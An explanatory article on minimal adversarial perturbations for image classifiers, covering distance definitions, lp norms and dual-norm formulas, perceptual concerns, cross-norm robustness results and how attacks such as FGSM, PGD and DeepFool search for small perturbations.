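# The smallest adversarial perturbation that changes a classifier's decision, and what attacks confined to part of the input reveal

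## What is the smallest adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a classifier's input that makes the classifier change its answer. Often the change is too small for a person to see. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a neural network labels "whale" beside a near-identical copy that the same network labels "turtle". Test accuracy does not measure this weakness, because it is computed on unaltered inputs. One way to measure it is to find the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer for a given input. The decision survives any smaller change, so a larger minimum means a more robust decision. Researchers have also restricted the perturbation to part of an image, such as the background, because the size needed there gives some information about how much the decision depends on that part.

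A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the input features, and returns a score for each possible class. For an image, the features are the pixel values, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A neural network's raw scores are called logits. The decision is the class with the highest score. The space of possible inputs splits into regions that share a decision, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where two regions meet and the top two scores tie. An adversarial example is an input that a perturbation has moved across that boundary.

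### Distance to the decision boundary

Write $F(x)$ for the decision at an input $x$, and $d$ for a perturbation, which is a list of changes with one entry per feature. The minimum distance at $x$ is

$$\rho(x) = \min_d \|d\| \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x+d) \neq F(x) \ \text{ and } \ x+d \ \text{is a valid input.}$$

A perturbation that attains this minimum is called a minimal adversarial perturbation, and there can be several of the same size. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns the list of changes into one number. Here it is the l2 norm, or ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The nearest point can be different under another norm.

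For an image, "valid" means only that every pixel stays within its permitted range, so a valid input need not be plausible. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) point out in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that the perturbed point may lie outside the data distribution. The minimum distance is measured to the nearest valid input with a different decision, even if a camera would never produce that image.

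Papers differ on whether a point exactly on the decision boundary, where the scores tie, counts as a change in the decision. Fawzi and colleagues count it. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, instead take the limit of ever smaller successful perturbations, which gives the same distance. The DeepFool algorithm enlarges its final perturbation by 2 percent so that the point lands clearly across the boundary.

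### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, simple algebra gives the minimum distance. Suppose a classifier has four features with weights $w = (4, 2, 2, 1)$. Its score is the weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and its decision switches when the score falls to 0. The input has a score of 5, and for now every feature may take any value.

A perturbation changes the decision if it lowers the score by 5. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a step of length $t$ changes the score by at most $t$ times the length of $w$, and only a step parallel to $w$ changes it by that much. The length of $w$ is $\sqrt{16+4+4+1} = 5$, so the shortest perturbation that changes the decision has length $5/5 = 1$. This perturbation is $-\frac{5}{25}w$, which lowers the four features by 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The score then drops by $3.2 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 5$, and the length of the step is $\sqrt{0.64+0.16+0.16+0.04}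 = 1$.

In general, the distance is $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$, where $b$ is the constant, and the smallest perturbation runs perpendicular from the input to the boundary. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states this formula as a lemma used to derive a bound on robustness. Because the formula divides by $\|w\|$, a high score does not guarantee a large distance. Multiplying the weights and the constant by ten raises the score to 50, but the boundary does not move and the distance is still 1.

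Requiring the perturbed input to be valid can increase the minimum distance. Suppose the first feature can fall by only 0.5 before it leaves its permitted range. It then contributes 2 points of the required drop, and the other three features must supply the remaining 3. Their weights (2, 2, 1) have length 3, so they need a combined step of length 1, and the whole perturbation has length $\sqrt{0.25 + 1}$, about 1.12. Any restriction on the perturbation either raises the minimum distance or leaves it unchanged.

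A classifier's accuracy does not determine its minimum distance, as a toy task from Fawzi and colleagues shows. Each image contains one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel also carries a tiny offset, $+a$ in the vertical class and $-a$ in the horizontal class. A linear classifier that adds up the brightness gets every image right, yet with $n$ pixels its minimum distance is only $\sqrt{n}\,a$. For four pixels and an offset of 0.05, that is 0.1. A classifier that uses the line's orientation can be just as accurate, but its smallest adversarial perturbation must visibly alter the line. A classifier that gives every image the same label has no adversarial perturbations, but it cannot distinguish the classes.

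### Which change counts

The definition above is untargeted, so the perturbation may change the decision to any other class. The targeted version is the smallest perturbation that produces a particular class chosen in advance. The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances, so requiring a particular class can never reduce the size of the perturbation needed.

The class with the second-highest score is not always the nearest one. For a linear classifier with several classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculate the distance to each other class by dividing the gap between its score and the predicted class's score by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. A class that trails by 2 points, with a difference of length 1, is at distance 2, while a class that trails by 3 points, with a difference of length 6, is at distance 0.5.

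*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, uses "error-specific" for targeted attacks and "error-generic" for untargeted ones, because security researchers already used "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or sample. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) allows an untargeted attack to aim at a chosen class to steer its search, and accepts any misclassification that results.

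The definition above requires the new decision to differ from the classifier's own prediction. Many evaluations, including that of Scionis and colleagues, instead require it to differ from the true label. The two versions give the same distance when the classifier is right. When it is already wrong, the distance is zero under the true-label version, because no change is needed, but still positive under the prediction version. Averages over a dataset are therefore larger under the prediction version, as Fawzi and colleagues note when they compare their definition with an earlier one.

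Which version is better depends on the purpose. Measuring a classifier's accuracy under attack requires the true label, because an input misclassified before the attack already counts as an error. A study of what a decision depends on can use the prediction, whether or not it is correct. Etmann and colleagues note that the prediction version also works on unlabelled data.

### The smallest change, or any change within a budget

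An attack can search for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision, or for any perturbation that does so within a fixed size, called the budget. Modas (2022) describes both problems in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*. In the fixed-budget problem, the attack maximises the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, over all perturbations up to the permitted size. In the minimum-norm problem, the attack minimises the perturbation's size, subject to a change of decision. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack software, sorts attacks into the same two families and notes that confident errors tend to need larger perturbations, while minimising the perturbation leaves the classifier only barely wrong.

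The two problems have different origins. According to Biggio and Roli, attacks on linear spam filters go back to 2004. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) extended such attacks to nonlinear classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, with malware in PDF files as the main case. They posed a fixed-budget problem because a defender can shift the decision threshold slightly and catch a file that only just crosses the boundary. In the linear example, the perturbation of length 1 brings the score to exactly 0, so a defender can undo it by moving the threshold to −1. An attacker with a budget of 2 can drive the score down to −5, well below that threshold.

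In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and posed the problem of finding the smallest perturbation, in l2 norm, that makes a classifier assign a chosen label while every pixel stays in its valid range. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to interpret what deep networks had learned and expected the smallest changes to appear in the background or in the object's structure. The changes turned out to be almost imperceptible. On handwritten digits, perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) made one small network misclassify every image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in that network, so the direction of a perturbation matters a great deal, and random directions are mostly harmless.

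Two 2015 papers made the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation a general measure of robustness. Fawzi and colleagues analyzed it theoretically, and DeepFool offered a fast way to estimate it. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) reported that the average perturbation that fools two well-known image networks has about a hundredth of the norm of a typical natural image.

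Finding the minimum distance and deciding whether a fixed budget is enough to change the decision would be interchangeable problems if both could be solved exactly. The minimum distance settles the question for every budget. If it is 1, the decision cannot change within a budget of 0.9 but can within 1.1. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, describe how a perfect fixed-budget solver yields the minimum distance by bisection, which halves the radius if the decision can change within it, enlarges it if not, and repeats to close in on the minimum. Real attacks can fail at a radius where a successful perturbation exists, and the bisection then settles on too large a value.

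Whether to look for the smallest perturbation or for a confident error within a fixed budget depends on what one wants to know. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that minimal perturbations suit the study of a classifier's sensitivity, while confident errors within a budget suit a security assessment. They also object that minimal perturbations support guarantees only about an average level of perturbation. This objection seems weaker now, because it applies only if one averages the distances. Scionis and colleagues instead use the individual distances to compute, for every budget, the share of inputs that withstand attack, whereas a fixed-budget test gives that share for only one budget. Biggio and Roli's point about confident errors still holds. For comparing parts of an image, the minimum distance is more informative.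 If two regions both allow a change of decision within a generous budget, a yes-or-no test cannot distinguish them, even if one needs a perturbation five times as large.

### Why deep networks yield only bounds

Deep networks have no formula like the one for linear classifiers. Many consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the linear formula applies within each piece. Etmann and colleagues show that the formula gives the exact distance when the piece containing the input extends at least to the decision boundary, but they add that this condition typically fails in practice. An exact method must then handle many pieces, because each unit is either on or off and $k$ units allow up to $2^k$ combinations.

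Computing the exact minimum distance for ReLU networks is NP-hard. This follows from a 2017 proof, which Weng and colleagues credit to Katz and co-workers, that exact verification of these networks is NP-complete. No algorithm can therefore compute the distance for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) contains a proof that the fixed-budget problem is also NP-hard when the permitted changes form a box. Weng and colleagues prove that, for the l1 norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee an approximation of the minimum distance within a factor of about the logarithm of the number of neurons, unless P = NP.

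These results concern worst cases. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that small random changes to every weight do not remove the worst-case hardness, even with one hidden layer, so the hardness does not depend on exact weight values. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. For some networks, the smallest perturbation can be found exactly. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used formal verification to construct adversarial examples and prove them minimal.

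Elsewhere, the minimum distance has to be bounded from above and below. A successful attack finds a perturbation whose size is an upper bound, and anyone can check that it changes the decision by running the classifier on the perturbed input. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation below some radius changes the decision.

The linear example shows both an upper and a lower bound. Suppose a crude attack lowers all four features by the same amount. The weights add up to 9, so each feature must fall by 5/9 to change the decision. This perturbation has length 1.11, a valid upper bound that is 11 percent too high. For the lower bound, suppose a crude proof uses the sum of the weights, 9, in place of the length of $w$, 5. The sum can never be smaller than the length, so the score falls by at most 9 per unit of distance, and no perturbation shorter than 5/9, or 0.56, can change the decision.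 The true value of 1 lies between the two bounds, and a better attack or a better proof would narrow the gap.

Most published distances for deep networks come from attacks alone, so any error in them is an overestimate. A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Without a lower bound, an attack's result of 1.11 is as compatible with a true distance of 0.1 as with one of 1.

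## How does the choice of norm change the answer?

The distances in the linear example are Euclidean. Another norm gives another distance for the same classifier and input, and often a different smallest perturbation. Research on adversarial examples mostly uses four norms:

- l0 counts the features that change. Turning a black pixel white costs the same as a barely visible change to it, so large changes are cheap if they are few.
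- l1 adds up the absolute changes. Moving one feature by 0.4 costs the same as moving four features by 0.1.
- l2 is Euclidean length. Moving one feature by 0.4 costs 0.4, while moving four by 0.1 costs only 0.2, so it pays to spread a change out.
- l-infinity is the largest change to any one feature. Once one feature has moved by 0.1, moving all the others by up to 0.1 adds nothing.

For any $p \geq 1$, the lp norm of a perturbation $d$ is $\|d\|_p = \left(\sum_i |d_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$, and l-infinity is the limit as $p$ grows. The l0 norm, which counts the nonzero entries of $d$, is not strictly a norm, because doubling $d$ doesn't change the count.

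### The dual-norm rule

The l2 distance for a linear classifier came from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Hölder's inequality extends the argument to other norms. It bounds the change in score, $|w \cdot d|$, by $\|w\|_q \|d\|_p$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. A perturbation that brings the score to 0 must therefore have an lp size of at least the score divided by $\|w\|_q$, and some perturbation always attains this bound:

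$$\rho_p(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the l1 and l-infinity norms are duals of each other. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) pairs the exponents the same way for every $p$ from 1 to infinity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extend DeepFool beyond l2 by applying this rule to linear approximations of a network.

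In the running example, the weights are (4, 2, 2, 1) and the score is 5. For l-infinity, the dual norm is the sum of the weights, 9, so the distance is 5/9. For l1, the dual norm is the largest weight, 4, so the distance is 5/4. The table lists four perturbations that each bring the score to 0, with their sizes in each norm.

| Amount by which each feature falls | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
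| 0.56, 0.56, 0.56, 0.56 | 4 | 2.22 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 4 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1.25, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.12 | 1 |

The uniform perturbation in the first row is the crude attack that overestimated the l2 distance by 11 percent, but it is optimal in l-infinity. The smallest l1 perturbation changes only the feature with the largest weight.

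The l0 norm has no dual-norm formula. If the features can move without limit, lowering the first one by 1.25 is enough, so the l0 distance is 1. If no feature may move by more than 1, the first feature can supply only 4 of the 5 points, and the l0 distance rises to 2. The same limit raises the l1 distance from 1.25 to 1.5 but does not change the l2 and l-infinity distances. Sparse perturbations, which change few features by a lot, reach the limits of the pixel range much sooner than spread-out ones.

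The norm can also determine which of two classifiers is more robust. A second classifier with weights (5, 0, 0, 0) and the same score of 5 has a distance of 1 in l1, l2 and l-infinity. It is as robust as the first classifier in l2, more robust in l-infinity (1 against 0.56) and less robust in l1 (1 against 1.25). Changing the norm can also reverse a ranking of image regions by the perturbation each requires.

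### Converting one norm into another

For a perturbation of $n$ features,

$$\|d\|_\infty \leq \|d\|_2 \leq \sqrt{n}\,\|d\|_\infty \quad \text{and} \quad \|d\|_2 \leq \|d\|_1 \leq \sqrt{n}\,\|d\|_2.$$

A perturbation reaches the lower limits when it changes a single feature, and the upper limits when it changes all features by the same amount. Minimum distances satisfy the same inequalities. For instance, the smallest l2 perturbation has an l-infinity norm no larger than its l2 norm, so the minimum l-infinity distance cannot exceed the minimum l2 distance.

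With four features, $\sqrt{n}$ is 2 and the conversion is informative, since an l-infinity distance of 0.56 puts the l2 distance between 0.56 and 1.11. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt{n}$ is about 388. If its l-infinity distance is 4/255, or about 0.016, its l2 distance could be anything from 0.016 to 6.1, and its l1 distance anything from 0.016 to 2,361.

These ranges are too wide to settle the questions that arise in evaluations. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Scionis and colleagues use reference budgets of 40 in l1, 3.0 in l2 and 4/255 in l-infinity. Withstanding every l-infinity perturbation up to 4/255 guarantees robustness to only half a percent of the l2 budget. Withstanding every l2 perturbation up to 3.0 guarantees robustness up to 0.0077 in l-infinity, about half of that budget, but only up to 3 in l1, where the budget is 40.

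Fawzi and colleagues suggest comparing two norms more fairly by choosing budgets whose permitted regions have equal volume. For large $n$, the l2 budget is then about $0.48\sqrt{n}$ times the l-infinity budget. In the 224 by 224 image, an l-infinity budget of 4/255 corresponds to an l2 budget of about 2.9, close to the 3.0 in use. However, equal volume guarantees nothing about robustness, because the two regions contain different perturbations.

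### How one perturbation gets several sizes

Even within one norm, published sizes may not be comparable. The simplest reason is that papers use different pixel scales. Changing the pixel range from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies l1, l2 and l-infinity sizes by 255 and leaves l0 unchanged. An l-infinity budget of "8" in one paper is usually the same as 8/255, or 0.031, in another.

Image resolution also affects the size of a perturbation under most norms. If each pixel of an image and its perturbation becomes a two-by-two block of identical pixels, the picture looks the same and the l-infinity size doesn't change, but the l2 size doubles and the l1 and l0 sizes quadruple. Comparing l2 budgets across datasets with different resolutions can therefore be misleading. The usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images, is 0.5. ImageNet's budget of 3.0 is six times as large, but if the images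 are 224 by 224, it allows a slightly smaller root-mean-square change per value (0.0077 against 0.0090).

An l0 distance depends on whether it counts whole pixels or individual colour values. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025), an attack that minimises l0, counts the red, green and blue values separately, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features rather than 1,024. A perturbation of 12 values may change anywhere from 4 to 12 pixels.

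Some authors divide the l2 size by another quantity. Szegedy and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so their 0.058 for handwritten digits of 784 pixels is an l2 size of about 1.6. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide by the l2 norm of the input, which gives GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, an average robustness of 0.0019. This ratio depends partly on the image. A perturbation of length 1 has a ratio of 0.01 on an image of length 100 and 0.005 on a brighter one of length 200. The ratio also depends on preprocessing, because subtracting the average colour from every image changes the denominator but not the perturbation.

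### Do norms track what people see?

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes the norm as a surrogate for human perception in image research and a somewhat arbitrary limit on the attacker elsewhere. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look similar to people.

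First, images can look alike and still be far apart. Sharif and colleagues give two examples of slightly rotated or shifted CIFAR-10 images that fool a classifier. In both, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differ from the original, and the l2 distance is at least 15.8. Robustness to small changes in a norm therefore does not guarantee robustness to rotations and shifts. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against l-infinity perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

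Second, two images can be close in a norm but look different. Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 online participants, who chose the label that best described each image. Some saw unaltered images, some saw ordinary adversarial examples, and some saw images with perturbations of similar or equal size, designed to mislead people as well as the network.

- In l0, a team member edited handwritten digits by hand, changing 4.5 percent of the pixels on average. Participants labelled 3 percent of these correctly, against 95 percent of the originals.
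- In l2, at a distance of 6 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93 to 57 percent.
- In l-infinity, at 0.1 on CIFAR-10, it fell from 91 to 36 percent. Ordinary adversarial examples of that size already lowered it to 79 percent.

The l0 result is the most damaging, because ordinary l0 attacks on the same digits changed about as many pixels. The other two tests used perturbations that are large by present standards. An l2 perturbation of 6 is twelve times the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and an l-infinity perturbation of 0.1 is about three times the usual budget of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds.

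Recent tests with viewers support that concession for small l-infinity perturbations. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) covers perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. Twenty-six volunteers saw each original beside its perturbed copy and said which was perturbed, or that the two were the same. At an l-infinity size of 4/255, they did no better than chance.

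At larger sizes, visibility depends heavily on the attack, even when the l-infinity budget is the same. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants saw 40 images from four attacks on models that process images and text, all with an l-infinity budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Told that half the images were perturbed, they had to pick the 20 most suspicious. They picked 84 percent of the images from one attack and about 30 percent from each of two others. Because they had to pick half, these figures can be used to rank the attacks but do not measure how often a viewer would notice each one unprompted.

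The location of a change in the image also matters. In *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) object that standard attacks treat all parts of an image equally, although viewers attend mostly to the foreground. They allow larger changes in the background and argue that a visible perturbation can still be unsuspicious.

### Do norms preserve the true class?

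A visible perturbation may leave the true class unchanged, so preserving the class is a separate requirement from being invisible. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 9 that are 3.21 apart in l2, and a 3 and a 7 that differ in 63 pixels. In l0, l1 and l2, such pairs are closer than a digit and a noisy but readable copy of it. In l-infinity, they are almost as far apart as two images can be, because some pixels change from black to white.

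Goodfellow had earlier used similar digits to argue for l-infinity. An l2 budget of 3.96 can turn a 3 into a 7, while an l-infinity budget of $3.96/\sqrt{784}$, or 0.14, is too small to allow this. Fawzi and colleagues call the comparison unfair, because the l2 region contains the whole l-infinity region and has a far larger volume. With equal volumes, the l-infinity budget would be about 0.3. They expect l-infinity to remain the better choice for digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but it can be the worse choice for other images. In their toy set of pale grey sports balls, a basketball and a football differ by less than 0.11 at every pixel, so an l-infinity budget of 0.11 is enough to change the class, while the l2 budget of equal volume is not. They conclude that the right norm depends on the application.

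### Perceptual distances, and the case for keeping norms

Some alternatives to norms, such as SSIM and LPIPS, are designed to agree with human judgement. SSIM compares local structure in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. LPIPS compares a trained network's internal activations on the two images, and lower values mean greater similarity. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), perturbations of 8/255 have an average LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop and resize and 0.006 for saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG. By this measure, the attack is about as mild as the crop. Norms are poorly suited to this comparison because a small shift changes so many pixels.

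These measures can also fail. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.95 between a portrait and a version with another person's face, but only 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly transformed copy. Recent papers are more cautious about what they infer from such scores. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports LPIPS values of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and does not call even the smallest perturbations imperceptible. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) likewise treats a lower LPIPS as lower measured distortion, not as evidence of what people can see.

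Another option is to keep using norms but choose $p$ more carefully. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied $p$ from 1 to 2 on four image datasets. To compare norms at equal effect, they set each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. Values of $p$ between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness. Both properties are common but indirect measures of how visible a perturbation is.

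Goodfellow notes that norms are also convenient to implement and to study mathematically, and the dual-norm rule is a good example. *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness* (2022) adds that a defence which fails against norm-limited perturbations is unlikely to be robust in real use. However, a defence that withstands them may still fail against a rotation.

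The perceptual objection affects how to interpret a distance more than whether to measure it. Whether a classifier's decision changes at an l2 distance of 0.3 doesn't depend on what people see. Claiming that the change is also invisible, or that the true class stays the same, requires evidence about people.

Outside images, there may be no perceptual standard for judging perturbations. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, work mainly with tabular data. They say the norm should fit the threat, but that researchers have chosen perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each dataset. Their method picks the size at which an ordinary model loses a tenth of its accuracy. Categories are also a problem because, once software numbers them 1 to 5, changing 1 to 2 is a smaller perturbation under a norm than changing 1 to 5, even if the order means nothing.

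### Does robustness carry over from one norm to another?

The main way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The perturbations in these examples have to be small in some chosen norm. By the dual-norm rule, a linear classifier becomes more robust in l-infinity when the sum of its absolute weights shrinks, and more robust in l1 when its largest absolute weight shrinks, so training it for one norm may not make it robust in the other. This reasoning only suggests that the same is true of deep networks, so experiments are needed to test it.

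Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defended models in all four norms. The table gives the robust accuracy of six CIFAR-10 models at the reference budgets and their l0 rank among the 20 CIFAR-10 models. The rank is based on the whole robustness-perturbation curve.

| Norm used in training | l1, budget 12 | l2, budget 0.5 | l-infinity, budget 8/255 | Rank in l0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity (Gowal) | 11.7% | 65.6% | 58.5% | 10 |
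| l-infinity (Rade) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% | 19 |
| l2 (Rade) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 5 |
| l1 (Jiang) | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 3 |
| l1, l2 and l-infinity (Maini) | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 2 |
| l0 (Zhong) | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 4 |

Budgets in different norms are not equivalent, so it is safest to compare models within a column. Robustness trained in l-infinity carries over to l2 far better than the inequalities guarantee. Withstanding 8/255 in l-infinity ensures robustness to only 0.031 in l2, yet about 65 percent of inputs survive l2 attacks at 0.5. It carries over poorly to l1. The two models labelled Rade share an architecture, but the l2-trained one is ten times as accurate under l1 attack as the other. The l0-trained model has almost no robustness in any other norm. Training on several norms at once gives more even results across norms but does not give the highest accuracy in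 any of the three accuracy columns.

Attacks can only overestimate robustness, so the low robustness estimates are more reliable than the high ones. Scionis and colleagues also caution that all their attacks rely on gradients, which some defences obscure.

Models trained against perturbations in the same norm can differ widely in their robustness to other norms. All ten ImageNet models in the study were trained against l-infinity perturbations, and two of them have nearly the same l-infinity robust accuracy, 45.3 and 46.1 percent. The first scores only 8.1 percent in l1 and 4.8 percent in l2, while the second scores 36.1 and 25.6 percent. The models come from different research groups, so the gap could come from architecture, data or training method.

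Training in l-infinity does worst against very sparse perturbations. On three ImageNet models trained this way, the σ-zero attack of Cinà, Villani and colleagues had to change a median of only 3, 13 and 23 colour values, compared with 5 on an undefended network. These medians count an already misclassified image as needing no change, which lowers them for less accurate models, so the 3 does not prove that training made that model more vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, the median was 11 for a model trained in l-infinity, 15 for one trained in l2, and 20 and 32 for two trained in l1. Training in l1 seems to help against sparse changes, but 32 values are only about 1 percent of the image.

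## How do attacks search for the smallest perturbation?

Most attacks on deep networks follow the gradient of a score, which lists how fast the score changes as each feature rises. For the linear classifier used above, the gradient is the weight vector (4, 2, 2, 1) at every input. In a deep network it varies from point to point, so an attack has to recompute it after every move. A forward pass through the network produces the scores, and a backward pass produces the gradient. Researchers usually measure an attack's computation by the number of passes.

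Many attacks work directly on the score gap, which is the predicted class's score minus another class's score. The gap is positive at the input and zero where the two classes tie.

For a linear classifier, one gradient is enough to compute the smallest perturbation exactly. Attacks start to differ when the boundary curves, and a small example shows most of the differences. Consider a classifier with two classes and two features, $a$ and $b$, which may have any value. Its score gap is $2 - a - b^2$, and the input is $(0, 0.5)$, where the gap is 1.75. The nearest point on the decision boundary is about $(0.31, 1.30)$, so the minimum l2 distance is 0.86. The boundary is a parabola, and its other arm has a local minimum of the distance at about $(0.72, -1.13)$, which is 1.78 from the input and closer than the boundary points on either side of it. A search that settles there cannot improve by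 small moves, and it returns a distance about twice the minimum.

### Running a fixed-budget attack at many budgets

A fixed-budget attack can estimate the minimum distance if one runs it at several budgets and keeps the smallest that works. The cheapest such attack is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla \mathrm{loss}(x)).$$

The fast gradient sign method moves every feature by $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it was designed for speed, not to find the smallest perturbation. On the linear classifier, however, it is optimal in l-infinity and lowers the score of 5 by $9\varepsilon$.

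Binary search then finds the smallest successful budget. In the linear example, the search starts with the range from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.5 lowers the score by only 4.5 and fails. Budgets of 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625 succeed, and 0.53125 fails. After five runs, the smallest successful budget is known to lie between 0.53125 and 0.5625 (the true value is 5/9, about 0.556), and each further run halves the range.

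Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones:

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_i + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla \mathrm{loss}(x_i))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. In l-infinity, it clips each feature's total change to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. In l2, it shortens any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$ to length $\varepsilon$. PGD usually starts from a random point in the region, so repeated runs can follow different paths.

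As with any bisection, missing a perturbation makes the answer too large. The single-step method also always uses the whole budget, so a larger step can jump over a narrow region of another class and land back in the original one. The method may then fail at a larger budget than one where it succeeded, which violates an assumption of binary search.

PGD can also stall because of rounding. It normally maximises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. With two classes and a logit gap of 2, the wrong class has a probability of 0.12. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes neither the classifier's decisions nor the size of the smallest perturbation, but the wrong class's probability drops to about $10^{-87}$. In 32-bit arithmetic that rounds to 0, and so does the gradient. Carlini and Wagner found this effect in networks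 trained with defensive distillation, which inflates the logits. The average sum of the logits' absolute values was 5.8 in an undefended network and 482 in a distilled one, where the cross-entropy attack of Szegedy and colleagues stopped making progress. Attacks that use the logit gap directly avoid this problem.

The other drawback is the amount of computation. Ten budgets with 100 steps each take 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes per image. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) cite the need to restart PGD at every budget as a reason to search for the minimum directly.

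### Stepping to a linearised boundary

DeepFool applies the exact linear formula to a network that is not linear, and corrects the error by repeating. Let $g_k(x)$ be the score gap between the originally predicted class and class $k$. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gap $g_k$ and its gradient $\nabla g_k$ for every other class.
2. Estimate the distance to each class's boundary as $|g_k| / \|\nabla g_k\|$, and choose the class with the smallest estimate.
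3. Move the point by $-\dfrac{g_k}{\|\nabla g_k\|^2}\nabla g_k$, which would reach that boundary exactly if the network were linear.
4. Stop if the decision has changed. Otherwise start again from the new point.

Suppose class A's score trails the predicted class's by 2 and the gradient of that gap has length 4, while class B trails by 1 and its gap has a gradient of length 1. The linearised boundaries are 0.5 and 1 away, so DeepFool takes a step of length 0.5 towards A, although B is the runner-up. This step closes the gap exactly in a linear network, since $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, but a gap of 0.2 might remain in a nonlinear one. If the gradient still has length 4, the next step towards A has length 0.05, unless another class has become nearer.

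The final perturbation is the sum of all the steps, plus the small enlargement mentioned earlier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that, with two classes, the procedure is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. They also describe it as greedy, with no guarantee of reaching the smallest perturbation. DeepFool finds a boundary point that may not be the nearest, just as Newton's method finds a zero that may not be the nearest. After the first step, it measures distances from the current point rather than the original input.

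In the curved example, the gradient at the input is $(-1, -1)$, with length 1.41, so the first step has length $1.75/1.41 = 1.24$. It lands at $(0.875, 1.375)$, where the gap is −0.77. The decision has changed, so DeepFool stops, with a perturbation 44 percent longer than the smallest one. Part of the error is overshoot, since the step crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.93. The rest comes from the step's direction, because the nearest boundary point lies in a different direction, at a distance of 0.86.

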